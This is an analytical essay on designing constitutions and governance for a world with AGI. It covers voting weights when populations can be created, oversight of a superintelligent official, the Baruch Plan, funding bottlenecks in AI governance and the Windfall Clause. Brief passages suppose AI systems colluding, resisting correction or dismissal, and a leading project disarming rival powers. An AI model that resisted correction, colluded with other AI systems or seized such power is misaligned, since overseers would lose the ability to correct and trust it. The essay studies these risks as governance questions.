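It works less well for choosing a good rule. The Boston engineers had a model of how rain and heat affect a reservoir, but nobody has a comparable model of how a voting rule and an automated army affect the chance of a coup. A computer could run all 729 scenarios, but only after somebody specified how institutions behave in each, and the results would mostly reflect those assumptions.

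Averages across scenarios can also hide the cases that matter most. A constitution might score well on average because it works in 700 of the 729 worlds, even though somebody seizes power permanently in the other 29. People under a permanent dictatorship couldn't adjust their strategy the way a city can build another reservoir when it finds its existing ones too small.

### Votes when someone can create voters

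The voting problem shows how hard it can be to repair even one rule. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers what would happen if the first project to build AGI became, in effect, a world government. Whoever controls the project decides what its AI systems aim for. If those systems then rapidly improved themselves or their successors, the project might gain a large enough lead to disarm every other power. Its members' votes would then decide far more than how the project is run. Forethought says it holds its conclusions weakly, and claims only that this scenario makes them more attractive, since other considerations could outweigh them.

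Karnofsky's reader had worried about copied digital voters. Forethought adds that a country might also raise human citizens quickly, using artificial wombs and robot carers. Suppose three countries run the project. A has 300 million people, and B and C have 100 million each. C then doubles its population every year while the others stay the same size.

| | C's population | C's share under one person, one vote | C's share under fixed weights | Voting power of one citizen of A, compared with one of C, under fixed weights |
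|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 million | 20% | 20% | Equal |
| After 1 year | 200 million | 33% | 20% | 2 times |
| After 2 years | 400 million | 50% | 20% | 4 times |
| After 3 years | 800 million | 67% | 20% | 8 times |

If each person has one vote, C reaches two-thirds of the votes in three years, enough to amend many constitutions without support from A or B. A and B could defend themselves by creating citizens too, so the rule would start a population race.

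Forethought therefore favours giving each country a fixed share, roughly in line with its population at the start, so that C gains nothing by growing. But the shares then stop matching the actual populations, as the last column shows, and Forethought acknowledges this tension. Whether the mismatch is unfair depends on whether C's 700 million new citizens are people with interests of their own or copies that C made to win votes. They could well be both, in which case C would be cheating but its citizens would still deserve a say.

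Giving every country one vote also fails. Forethought estimates that around 100 smaller countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. A country could also gain votes by splitting in two.

A compromise might update the shares every ten years and count new citizens only once they turn eighteen. This would suit a world that changes over decades, but if change took only months, the whole transition could finish before the first update, and the compromise would work like fixed weights. If C's new citizens included an army, C might also use force before they were counted. The best voting rule therefore depends on who counts as a member, how fast change comes and who controls force. Forethought proposes making the whole arrangement temporary, and other researchers reached the same conclusion.

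More facts would not settle every dispute about membership, because people can agree about what would happen and still disagree about how bad it is. Forethought prefers a coalition of democracies to a body that includes all countries, partly because going from one ruler to a hundred million represented people is a gain of eight orders of magnitude, while extending representation from hundreds of millions of people to all eight billion adds only about one more. Someone in an excluded country could accept these numbers and still object that several billion people would have no vote.

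### Whether existing standards apply to a superintelligent official

Even a designer who knew all six facts would need standards for judging a constitution. In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) argued that the usual standards rest on an unstated assumption of "cognitive comparability", meaning that governors and governed have roughly comparable minds.

Several well-known theories of politics seem to require that citizens can understand and judge how they are governed. John Rawls thought the use of political power must be justifiable to citizens by reasons they could accept, so they must be able to follow those reasons. Philip Pettit held that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person is kind and never uses it. To check such power, people have to recognise when interference is arbitrary. Joseph Raz allowed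 that an authority may be legitimate without explaining itself if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, but people must then be able to judge from its record whether it does.

Rost tested the assumption on an imaginary case in which a superintelligent system holds one limited office, such as checking whether states comply with a treaty. Existing governments keep all their other powers. People can suspend or dissolve the office, and it lapses unless they renew it. Rost assumed that the system tries to do its job, so any failure comes from the difference in ability, not malice. Rost first applied each of the test's six dimensions to an existing institution.

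| Dimension | What it requires | Existing institution | Type of failure with a superintelligent official |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Citizens can assess the grounds for its authority | Software that scores criminal defendants for risk | Requires new theory |
| Accountability | Someone can make it explain itself and can penalise it | Independent central banks | Contingent |
| Corrigibility | People can correct it or shut it down | Dictators in the Roman republic | Contingent, though disputed |
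| Non-domination | The governed can contest and restrain what it does | European Commission | Requires new theory |
| Subsidiarity | It handles only what lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments' right to object to draft EU laws | Open to better design |
| Resilience | The wider system survives if it fails | Financial regulation after 2008 | Open to better design |

A contingent failure depends on the limits of current technology. Accountability might improve, for example, if researchers learned to read an AI system's reasoning reliably. A failure that is open to better design would persist even with perfect tools, but a different institution might avoid it. It could, for instance, use several AI systems so that no single breakdown is fatal. When a failure requires new theory, designers don't yet know what success would look like. For example, nobody has worked out what it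 means to contest a decision made by something that outperforms its critics at every relevant task.

Rost's most useful observation is that these failures are connected. A central bank may be secretive, but legislators can still question its head and appoint someone else, so weakness in one check doesn't disable the others. But if overseers can't evaluate an AI system's performance, they also can't follow its explanation, decide whether it deserves a penalty or tell whether they should contest its decision. Checks that used to be independent would then fail together, so adding more of them would add less safety than a designer expected.

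The broader conclusion is weaker than it looks. Rost considers the objection that standards from democratic theory were bound to fail an official nobody can understand, and replies that the same standards give mixed results for existing institutions. That shows the standards can distinguish one human institution from another, but not that a superintelligent official ever had a chance of passing. Rost also calls a difference in ability "radical" when it disables the oversight that works today, so oversight fails under a radical difference by definition. Whether AGI would create such a difference is a separate, unanswered question.

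The argument may also depend on there being only one superintelligent system. Most citizens can't follow a central bank's models now, so they rely on economists outside the bank who can, and who would gain by exposing a mistake. This requires some competent and independent critics, but not that every citizen match the bank's expertise. Rost's imaginary case has no such critics because it contains only one superintelligent system. Rost accepted that several systems checking each other could change the results for resilience and non-domination, and suggested that any workable proposal would need them. That is hard to reconcile with listing non-domination among the problems that better design can't solve. Rival AI systems would not be a complete answer, because they might collude, and people would still have to decide which one to believe.

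Much also depends on why people can't follow the system's reasoning. It may be opaque, meaning they lack the tools to read it, or incomprehensible, meaning they could not follow it even with full access. Rost conceded that if the problem is opacity, legitimacy becomes a technical matter. Between these cases, people can sometimes check an answer they could never have found, as when a computer verifies every step of a long proof. Few political decisions allow this. No one can verify line by line that a treaty will prevent a war, and waiting to see the results is a poor test of a system that can influence both the results and the statistics about them.

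So the argument applies only to worlds in which an AI system holds real authority and nobody of similar ability is independent enough to check it. For those worlds, a designer would lack both a forecast and a settled way to tell a good constitution from a bad one. The argument does not establish that no institution could govern a world with AGI.

### Dafoe's prediction and the attempt to control nuclear weapons

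In 2018 Dafoe had compared ideal governance to the master plan for a city, but in his 2020 essay he predicted that any blueprint drawn up many years in advance for the international control of AI was "almost guaranteed to fail", because too much would depend on the strength of governments, the kind of danger AI posed, the points at which anyone could control its development, and the state of world politics. A constitution for a whole world with AGI would depend on all of these and more.

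His evidence came from nuclear weapons. In 1913 the novelist H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs and sketched their effects on world politics, which helped the physicist Leo Szilard recognise early that such weapons would need global control. Wells was right about the general problem three decades ahead, but he could not have foreseen what decided the negotiations of 1945 and 1946, including Soviet espionage, the rules of the UN Security Council, the characters of Truman and Stalin, and quarrels over Eastern Europe.

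The most serious plan of that period was the Acheson-Lilienthal Report, which Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946) published as *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*. Its five authors included a telephone company president and the physicist who had led the design of the bomb. The report proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own the world's uranium supply, run every dangerous plant, and spread the plants among countries so that none would gain a decisive advantage if the arrangement collapsed. It offered this "not as a final plan, but as a place to begin", and left the questions that would arise in negotiations to the negotiators.

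They had unlimited access to the American bomb project and still got an important fact wrong. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) points out that the plan had the Authority supply countries with "denatured" nuclear material that could fuel a power station but not a bomb. Experts at the time believed this was possible, but it isn't.

Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Truman had appointed to negotiate at the United Nations, then changed the plan. The original report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting mistrust of the Soviet Union. According to the US Department of Energy's *Negotiating International Control*, Baruch insisted on guaranteed punishment for violators, which no country could veto. Zaidi and Dafoe add that his version began with a survey of Soviet resources, which would have exposed Soviet secrets before the United States gave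 up anything comparable. Baruch presented the plan on 14 June 1946, and five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed banning the weapons first and discussing inspection afterwards. In the vote that December, ten countries supported Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and by early 1947 the plan had failed.

This history is weaker evidence for Dafoe's prediction than it first appears. The consultants wrote the 1946 plan in under two months, after Hiroshima rather than many years in advance, so they knew what the weapon could do. Zaidi and Dafoe judged the plan's failure "overdetermined", meaning that more than one cause would have been enough to produce it. Stalin was committed to building a bomb, many American officials wanted to keep theirs, and any inspection thorough enough to reassure one side would have looked like a threat to the other. Better foresight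 about the technology would not have removed these conflicts. The error about denatured material supports Dafoe more directly, but it did not cause the plan to fail.

If a plan failed even when the bomb already existed, an earlier plan would plausibly have had even less chance, but this inference rests on a single case. Zaidi and Dafoe also list ways AI differs from nuclear weapons. States controlled early nuclear technology, while companies do most AI development. Inspectors can detect a nuclear test more easily than a dangerous AI project. And a country that can already retaliate after any attack gains little from more bombs, whereas more capable AI may keep bringing military advantages. Most of these differences would make a blueprint for AI harder to write.

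A plan that nobody adopts has not necessarily failed, because it can still give later planners options. Governments never created the Authority, but efforts to control nuclear weapons continued. *you need to know about the baruch plan* (2026) recounts how a much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957, and treaties on testing and proliferation came later. *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* returns to the idea of an international monopoly, this time for AI, after finding problems with both non-proliferation and verified limits on development.

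### What planning can teach

Dafoe accepted that work on a plan could be useful even if the plan failed, and quoted Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He thought he had learned a great deal from studying the international control of AI. Most of it was hard to write down, but he believed he could apply it to whatever situation arose. He thought the aim was to have competent and trusted people ready to write a plan when the time came.

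The 1946 consultants had a similar experience. They began so discouraged that they expected only to list some options and the weaknesses of each. After a month of studying the facts, the five men, who had started with very different views, agreed on the essentials of a plan. They thought others would agree too if they went through the same process.

If trying to design an institution is as good a preparation as this reply claims, the field had a reason to do more of it, even if it expected every blueprint to fail. But Dafoe did not show that designing a distant constitution teaches more than working on a nearer problem, such as how to verify an arms agreement. Work on the nearer problem also trains people, and somebody may use the result. Lessons that researchers can't write down are also lost when those researchers leave the field.

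### What had become clearer by 2026

The clearest progress since 2018 has been in understanding what advanced AI looks like and who builds it. *Advanced AI Governance* lists ten possible technical routes to advanced AI, including imitating the brain and simulating evolution, but notes that attention had shifted to scaling up existing types of systems. Companies now build the leading models. Designers can therefore study real charters, such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and run experiments on systems that may resemble future participants.

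It is less clear who would control AGI once it existed. Forethought still considers it possible that a company, a single government or a group of governments would. It expects a government to step in if a private project came close to AGI, because the government starts with far more force and can watch what the company does. The voluntary accord that technology executives signed around the White House summit of September 2026 fits this expectation, but it falls far short of a government takeover.

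Researchers don't know how fast change will come, what will happen to human labour, or who will control force. Forethought's note describes one scenario in which bottlenecks slow AI down and existing governments cope, and another in which the leading project automates more than 99% of the economy and disarms every other military power without bloodshed. It concludes that current evidence can't rule out a very fast and concentrated transition. Forecasts for the arrival of AGI have moved earlier, which leaves less time to answer these questions.

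It has not become much clearer who should count as a member either. Software agents that anyone can copy now exist, so a population race is easier to imagine than it was in 2018. But whether such agents could ever deserve a vote is a moral question as well as a technical one.

As for AI systems in office, Rost reports that researchers can now examine the inner workings of the large models that companies deploy. These methods identify individual features of a model's processing but do not yet explain its decisions. No one has shown how to guarantee that a system able to resist correction would accept it. A designer in 2026 could therefore write a clause that lets people dismiss an AI official without knowing whether the official would comply.

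## Why findings had no clear route to a decision

Suppose that, despite the thin evidence and the unknown facts about the future, a researcher correctly concludes that an AGI project should have two governing chambers. One would represent the project's members. The other, chosen differently, would have to agree before the project took any irreversible step.

A governance design changes nothing until someone close to an AGI project reads it, is convinced by it, and has power when the project chooses its structure. The project must also be able to adopt the design, and the design must then survive. Research funders call this chain of conditions a path to impact.

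### Five steps from a paper to an institution

Nobody has measured how likely each step in this chain is to succeed. The figures below are invented to show the effect of multiplying these probabilities, and each assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded.

| Step | Illustrative chance | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone close to a future AGI project reads the finding | 30% | 30% |
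| The reader believes it | 40% | 12% |
| The reader holds power when the project chooses its structure | 20% | 2.4% |
| The project can adopt two chambers | 30% | 0.72% |
| The design survives | 40% | 0.29% |

The combined chance is about 1 in 350, although each step has at least a one in five chance. If every step had a 50% chance, the combined chance would still be only about 3%.

Multiplying probabilities like this can mislead, because anyone can make a plan look hopeless by splitting it into more steps. The table also leaves out other routes, such as a reader who never holds power but drafts the charter for someone who does. If the project might end up governing the world, a 1-in-350 chance of improving its constitution could easily justify a few years of one person's work. The table is more useful for showing where effort would help. Doubling the chance at any step doubles the total,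 but a more rigorous argument for two chambers mostly raises the chance at the second step.

Researchers have little control over the third step, timing. Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking on AI governance, guessed in *A personal take on longtermist AI governance* (lukeprog, 2021) that people would make many of the most important decisions during a "crunch time" of perhaps 2 to 15 years. If it came this century, he thought it would most likely start between 2025 and 2060. He expected the decision-makers to be mainly technology and security officials in the United States, China and a few other places, along with the heads of companies with enormous computing power. A paper from 2018 would have to reach them or their advisers, and they would have to remember it for years.

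Adopting a new system of governance is hard because, as Karnofsky noted, an organisation can normally change its rules only by following its existing ones. For example, a board with complete control would have to vote to create a second chamber that could block its decisions. One reader told Karnofsky that the problem was less finding the perfect system than "how to get there from here".

A project could adopt the researcher's two-chamber design in full and still lose most of the benefit by appointing nearly the same people to both chambers, since whatever misleads one would probably mislead the other. OpenAI already has something close to two chambers. Its nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors, can veto major transactions, and can block company actions that bear on safety. But according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *AI Corporate Governance and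 Ben & Jerry's Risk* (2026), the foundation has put all but one of its own directors on the company's board.

Google's purchase of the AI lab DeepMind in 2014 is an example of a slower failure. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* recounts that Hassabis, the lab's co-founder, sold the lab on conditions meant to prevent military uses of its technology, and that Google has since agreed to let the US Department of War use its models for almost anything, including autonomous weapons. In August 2026 the lab also lost its chief executive post. In *How stalled models missed deadlines and staff burnout lead to the unraveling* (2026), three of the lab's engineers told Fortune that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, though a Google spokesperson described Hassabis's new role as expanded.

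Outsiders can't always tell whether a design is still working. AI Lab Watch's *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* warned that Anthropic's stockholders could apparently overrule or even abolish the trust. The agreement that would show whether they can is still unpublished.

### When reaching a goal could do harm

The example so far is based on the assumption that two chambers would be an improvement. They might stop one faction from seizing the project, but they might also deadlock in an emergency and leave the decision to whoever controls the computers.

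Funders face the same doubt about much nearer aims. In Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020), Muehlhauser called these aims "intermediate goals", meaning things like laws or technical standards that people pursue because they expect them to improve the final outcome. Tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe, or it might shift AI development to countries with lower safety standards. Faster AI progress might make everyone richer and so reduce political conflict over fixed resources, but it would also leave less time to prepare.

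Muehlhauser was unsure whether anyone could reach such goals and whether reaching them would do good or harm. He called the second problem "sign uncertainty" because the effect could be positive or negative. He had encountered it more often in AI governance than in technical work on making AI systems do what their designers want.

His worked example compares two grants of $1 million each. The first has a 60% chance of achieving roughly nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit. Its expected value is

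(0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 100) = 40 units

so each unit costs $25,000. The second grant has the same 40% chance of producing 100 units, but a 20% chance of destroying 100 units and a 40% chance of achieving nothing. Its expected value is

(0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units

or $50,000 a unit. The second grant is twice as likely to do great good as great harm, and it still buys half as much. A funder that insisted on a unit for every $40,000 would make the first grant and refuse the second. If the chance of harm rose to 40%, the expected value would be zero.

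Open Philanthropy was willing to fund long shots, most of which would achieve little, in the hope that a few would succeed enormously. The example shows why that tolerance doesn't extend to uncertainty about whether a grant will help or harm. A failed long shot wastes only its own budget, but a harmful grant also cancels the benefit of a successful one.

The value of the two-chamber research is roughly the chance that a project adopts and keeps the design, multiplied by the design's expected effect. Better publicity raises that chance, which makes things worse if the expected effect is negative. If nobody knows whether the effect is positive or negative, a funder has little reason to pay for publicity.

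Views on whether a goal is good or bad can also change quickly. In April 2023, Muehlhauser (2023) wrote in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy* that a year earlier he had weakly favoured American subsidies for chip factories and AI research. He now weakly expected them to do more harm than good, partly because they would probably bring transformative AI sooner, and he said more analysis could change his mind again. If a full-time specialist can change his mind about a subsidy within a year, funders have reason to be cautious about a constitution for a post-AGI world, which no one has yet observed.

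### Muehlhauser's three bottlenecks

By 2021 Muehlhauser had a more detailed explanation of why Open Philanthropy could not spend money on AI governance as fast as it wished. The first bottleneck was people. He estimated that only a few thousand people in the world were primarily longtermists, and very few of those had the skills and interest to work on AI governance. (For comparison, he noted that an online forum for people opposed to having children had about 105,000 members.)

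A funder short of longtermists can pay other people to pursue the right goals, and most of Open Philanthropy's grants in this area did go to people with no known sympathy for longtermism. But the funder has to know which goals are right. The second bottleneck was the lack of this knowledge, which Muehlhauser called strategic clarity. The third was that research into which goals are worth pursuing is itself hard to hand to outsiders, because people approach a question differently when they aren't thinking about the very long run. The shortage of longtermists therefore kept the goals unclear, which made it hard to delegate work to other people.

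After hundreds of hours discussing possible goals with other veterans of the field, Muehlhauser reported "very little consensus" on which ones would do more good than harm. The veterans also disagreed on more basic questions, including whether faster or slower AI progress would be safer and whether anyone could reliably align an AGI built with existing methods. He thought there might be even less agreement than a few years earlier, perhaps because the field had more veterans and so more opinions. Several people, including Muehlhauser, had tried to do better, but he judged that recent work had added only a little clarity.

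The commenter weeatquince, who later pointed Karnofsky to the example of nuclear regulation, disputed this. They thought that hardly anyone had tried the work and that it looked fairly tractable. They expected a serious attempt to have produced things like a published list of plausible goals, scenario plans, or tabletop exercises in which people act out a crisis, but had seen very little of this. Staff at several institutes had also repeatedly told them that research connecting long-run aims to present policies was another organisation's job.

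The reader proposed a first goal of making sure that people with influence over AI would be prepared to decide well when the time came. This suggested specific measures, such as clear lines of responsibility when armed forces buy AI. Muehlhauser answered that a fair amount of such work had been done in private over the years and had usually failed to convince anyone who didn't already share its conclusions. There was no consensus even on goals like making governments better informed about AI, in some cases because people doubted they would matter much.

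These accounts are compatible, and together they strengthen the reader's complaint. Outsiders can't correct or build on a private memo, so a field that does its strategic thinking in private may repeat the same argument for years. The failures Muehlhauser described are evidence that the work is hard, but weaker evidence about what open, systematic work would have achieved.

Open Philanthropy soon paid for some of the missing work. For its *Survey on intermediate goals in AI governance*, Rethink Priorities sent questions to 229 people it thought knowledgeable in late 2022 and received 107 responses. The survey asked how they would feel about funding for each of 53 possible goals, and what overall plan they thought could bring humanity safely through the arrival of transformative AI. A survey like this can show where experts disagree, but not which of them is right.

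Experts agreed more easily on measures that an AI company could take at once. Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, in *New Survey*, found overwhelming support among 51 experts from AI labs, universities and civil society for practices such as assessing a model's risks before release and letting outsiders audit it. People can support these practices without a theory of the post-AGI world. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, apply similar reasoning to governments. They want governments to avoid overregulating now while building the capacity to act later.

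Ideal-governance research could have helped with the second bottleneck, because whether an intermediate goal is good or bad depends on where it leads. Merging rival AGI projects into one, for example, looks good if people can govern a single project well and disastrous if they can't, so judging that goal requires studying how to govern a single project. A sound case for two chambers would be part of the answer, but it would not have settled most of the disputes Muehlhauser listed, which concerned how AI would behave and how fast it should arrive.

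### How much of the value is in the written answer

Dafoe argued in his September 2020 essay that it is a mistake to track a piece of writing, as the five-step chain does. He proposed a two-stage "asset-decision model", in which research produces assets that later help somebody make an important decision well. An asset can be a written answer, a technical solution, a competent adviser, a shared sense of the risks, or the credibility and connections that get an expert a hearing.

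Under what Dafoe called the product model, most of the value of research lies in its written answers to specific questions. This model suits vaccine research, where everyone can see in advance what the product is for. For AI governance, he preferred the "field-building model", in which most of the value comes from making researchers more capable, giving them authority, and training and placing junior people. He estimated that perhaps 80% of the value of AI governance research lay outside the written product. He thought the product's share was higher for technical AI safety, but still below half.

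The 80% figure is Dafoe's judgment, and he gave no calculation for it. He led a research centre that trained such people, so he was well placed to know but also had a stake in the answer. He thought the best way to build a field might still be to aim for good research products, much as governments award science grants on the merits of the research but justify the spending by the skills and networks it creates.

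Taken at face value, the estimate greatly weakens the argument from the five-step chain. If an average governance project is worth 100 units, 20 come from the written product and 80 from everything else. A study of two chambers that no project adopted would lose the 20 units but could keep the other 80. Unlike a paper, a trained adviser can also wait for the right moment, notice that a particular company needs something other than two chambers, and explain the idea to a sceptical founder.

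But 80% is an average, and the by-products depend on the subject. Someone who studies export controls on chips gets to know the chip industry and the officials who regulate it, whereas designing an AGI constitution may teach a researcher a lot of political theory without introducing them to a single official, and could lose them credibility with officials who find the topic fanciful. If that halved the by-products, the same study would be worth 40 units rather than 80. The last three steps of the chain still apply to advisers, because their value also depends on later decisions. They have to reach someone with power, and the design they recommend has to last.

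In a footnote to his essay, Dafoe also made an exception that matters more for ideal governance than for any other part of the field. He wrote that the product model becomes more appropriate as a problem becomes clearer and more urgent and demands a written solution. His extreme example was drafting a constitution for an important new institution, though he thought the drafters' unwritten knowledge would matter even then. On this view, the sensible investment in 2020 was a small group of people who could draft a constitution for an AGI project at short notice. The field built many kinds of expertise after 2020, but Karnofsky's experience suggests that it still lacked this kind two years later.

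### People who asked for advice

By Karnofsky's count, more than three organisations had at least seriously considered an unusual structure and had nobody to advise them. He wished he could offer them an adviser, in Dafoe's terms, who knew the whole literature and could "walk you through the pros and cons".

This is the best evidence against the claim that ideal-governance findings had no route to a decision. A founder who asks for advice will almost certainly read it and can probably act on it. In the illustrative table, the chances might then be 95% for reading the finding, 60% for believing it and 60% for being able to adopt two chambers. Survival stays at 40%, and the third step stays at 20% because most companies that ask will never build AGI. The product of these probabilities rises from 0.29% to about 2.7%, more than nine times as much, although the finding itself is no better.

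Karnofsky's account is second-hand and covers only a handful of organisations, which he did not name. These organisations also asked about governing companies rather than the whole world. Still, a company that expects its technology to affect everyone faces a small version of the larger problem before AGI exists.

Some founders got help from lawyers instead. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by outside lawyers who helped design the trust, describes how it gives experts in AI and ethics a growing say over Anthropic's board. So demand for such help was strong enough for a company to pay for it. Lawyers can make a structure valid and enforceable, but whether a trust can restrain founders and investors over decades is a question about institutions as much as law, and Karnofsky had found almost nobody who studied it.

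Requests have since come from more senior people. *Demis Hassabis on the new coming age* reports that Hassabis asked for a standards body within the US government to oversee the leading AI companies. His model was FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. This proposal is closer to ordinary regulation than to a constitution for a world with AGI, but somebody would still have to decide who appoints the body's members and how to keep the companies from controlling it.

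### Building principles in while the stakes are low

Dafoe's 2018 agenda had suggested that researchers need not wait for a crunch time, because present and future governance problems overlap extensively. An alliance of countries developing AI today would already need a commitment to the common good and a way to assure its members that its leaders were governing properly. A future system would need these too, though it would have to represent more people, might have to compete with military and economic rivals, and would have far more at stake. Researchers could therefore try to put long-run principles into current institutions. This would shorten the path to impact because the people who could adopt those principles already hold power.

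The agenda's example is a promise to share wealth. Suppose ten companies each have a one-in-ten chance of being the only one to earn $1 trillion from AI. They agree in advance that the winner will keep half and divide the rest equally among the other nine, who would get about $56 billion each. Each company expects $100 billion on average with or without the agreement:

(0.1 × $500 billion) + (0.9 × $55.6 billion) ≈ $100 billion

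With the agreement, though, every company would end up with something. A company values its first $56 billion more than its second $500 billion, so all ten should want to sign. Once the winner is known, the same promise would cost it $500 billion, and it would have a strong reason to refuse. Dafoe added that people care less about costs far in the future, which also makes early promises easier to obtain.

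This is a good argument for acting early on some matters, and it explains why waiting for more information has a downside. It works best for rules that people would accept without knowing their own future position. It helps less with the two-chamber question, where the difficulty is knowing whether the design works.

It also leaves the last step of the chain in place. A company that has won $1 trillion, and perhaps the strongest AI in the world, may be able to break its promise, so the signatories would need an institution able to enforce it. A principle that is hard to remove also does lasting damage if it turns out to be wrong. One person, one vote would have seemed an obvious principle to build in before anyone thought of voters who could be copied. Early rules are safer when they require later review or only keep power divided until people know more.

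### The Nunn-Lugar Act

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with a case in which research influenced a decision. In August 1991, a failed coup left the Soviet Union close to collapse, with more than 27,000 nuclear weapons on its territory. Sam Nunn and Les Aspin, who chaired the armed services committees of the US Senate and House, proposed spending $1 billion on humanitarian aid to the Soviets and on dismantling part of their arms complex. The Los Angeles Times' *$1-Billion Soviet Aid Plan Cut From Pentagon's Bill* reported in November that strong opposition from both parties and indifference from the White House had forced them to drop the plan.

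About a week later, on 21 November, Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar invited a group of colleagues to breakfast. As *Case study traits of contributors to a significant policy* recounts, the Harvard physicist Ashton Carter presented a new report on where the Soviet weapons were and how they might go astray. The Carnegie and MacArthur foundations had funded the work. After an earlier briefing for the two senators, Carter had worked with their aides on a bill.

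The resulting law, the Nunn-Lugar Act, let the Defense Department spend up to $400 million to move, store and destroy the weapons, according to *The Nunn-Lugar program*. By 2013 the programme had eliminated more than 7,600 nuclear warheads. In a 1995 speech published by the Clinton White House, Nunn said the report had "an astounding effect" and that he and Lugar had built a consensus within three or four weeks.

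The historian Benjamin Soskis (2013), in *Nunn-Lugar Report*, examined how much of this the research had caused. Congress rejected one version of the idea and accepted a similar one within weeks, which allows a rough comparison. Several senators who had opposed the first plan changed their minds after the briefing. But Nunn had also gained a Republican partner in the meantime, and Nunn was already worried about the weapons before he saw the report. One study that Soskis consulted credits the sense of urgency more to Soviet officials who came to Washington to ask for help. Soskis concluded that Nunn might have passed a similar law without the report, but almost certainly not as fast, and speed mattered because the Soviet Union was about to break up.

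All five steps in the illustrative chain went well here. The senators heard the findings in person from an expert they had reason to trust, and they already met regularly with a Carnegie-funded group on the spread of weapons. They controlled a bill moving through Congress. Adoption required money and a vote but no constitutional change, and the programme was still running more than twenty years later. Some of its designers went on to manage it, which helped. NTI (2012) notes that Carter and his colleague William Perry took senior posts in President Clinton's Defense Department, where Perry became secretary.

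The case fits Dafoe's model well. Carnegie had started funding research on avoiding nuclear war in 1983, eight years before anyone needed this report, and that funding supplied the experts and the relationships. The report still mattered, because it gave Carter something specific to show the senators when they were ready to act.

The example is also one that people remember because it succeeded, so it is weak evidence of how often research has such an effect. Muehlhauser used it only to show how large the effect can be. Carter's research concerned weapons that already existed, held by a state that was visibly failing. Almost nobody thought that losing track of them would be good, so keeping track of them was clearly worthwhile. A researcher arguing for two chambers in 2020 had no such crisis to point to, and could not have shown a committee that the design would do more good than harm.

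## How some long-run questions were made workable

A few researchers kept working on how to govern a world with AGI despite these obstacles. Most of them made progress by asking narrower questions, such as what a company might sign today or what powerful states had accepted in the past, instead of which constitution would be best.

A narrower question is a good substitute if a designer can learn something about the original question from its answer, and if somebody could find out that the answer is wrong. If it doesn't meet both conditions, someone else still has to make the hard choice.

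### Directions of change instead of an end state

People who disagree about politics today will probably disagree about the best constitution for a world with superintelligence. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) looked for something such people could still agree on. They took no side between existing political views and asked how the arrival of superintelligence should change each one. They called this a "vector field" approach, after the diagrams in which physicists draw an arrow at every point to show the direction of a force.

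Suppose someone today gives a goal such as economic equality an emphasis of X. If superintelligence brings special circumstances Y, that person should change the emphasis to f(X), where f depends on Y. This method works if f is simple. For example, a libertarian might give equality 1 point out of 10 and a socialist 7. If f adds 2 points, both move in the same direction, to 3 and 9, but they are still six points apart. A legislature that has to set one tax rate is therefore not much closer to a decision.

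Bostrom and colleagues drew one of their clearest policy directions from economic growth. Paying all 7.6 billion people then alive $40,000 a year would cost about $304 trillion, or two to four times the world's output in 2017. If the economy grew to 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or about six doublings, the same payment would take only 5% of output. In a world that rich, a government that cared only slightly about poverty could afford to end it. Whether the people in charge cared a little or not at all would then matter most. They called this slight concern "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematician's symbol for a tiny positive quantity.

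Fairness and consent also suggest directions for policy. A girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would still share the risk of a catastrophe, so anyone who cares about fairness should want her to share the benefits too. If an AI system could talk almost anybody into almost any deal, a person's agreement would no longer show that the deal was acceptable. People might then need an AI adviser of their own before their consent counted.

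The result was a list of twelve desiderata, or properties that a good plan should have. Almost all the evidence for them is argument from assumptions, and Bostrom and colleagues said openly that superintelligence was one of these. They also explained that the method would fail if superintelligence meant something different for every ideology, because f would then be no more than a "lookup table" and researchers would have to go back to examining each ideology separately.

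Bostrom and colleagues came close to that failure on the speed of progress. People who care most about their own survival have a reason to want superintelligence soon, because it might cure ageing while they are still alive. People who care most about future generations have less reason to hurry. Bostrom and colleagues put both concerns under one heading, "expeditious progress", and accepted that the weight given to each would depend on a person's values.

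Some of the desiderata also conflict, much as security and autonomy did in Dafoe's agenda. Fast constitutional change, for example, would help a good government keep up with events but also help a bad one entrench itself. Bostrom and colleagues did not give the twelve desiderata weights that would settle such conflicts. They left concrete proposals to later research, and expected that each proposal would have to suit a particular government or company.

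### A promise made before anyone knows who will win

The principle that everyone should benefit doesn't settle who should pay or how much. In his 2018 research agenda, Dafoe suggested that companies promise to share an AI fortune before anyone knows who will earn it. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019) developed this suggestion into the outline of a contract in *The Windfall Clause*. They asked what an AI company could agree to now, rather than how a world with AGI should distribute its wealth.

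A company that signs the Clause promises to donate part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The rates rise in bands, as in an income tax. The thresholds are shares of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year, because dollar thresholds would become outdated as the economy grew. In the worked example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars).

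| Profits as a share of gross world product | Rate | Profit in this band | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

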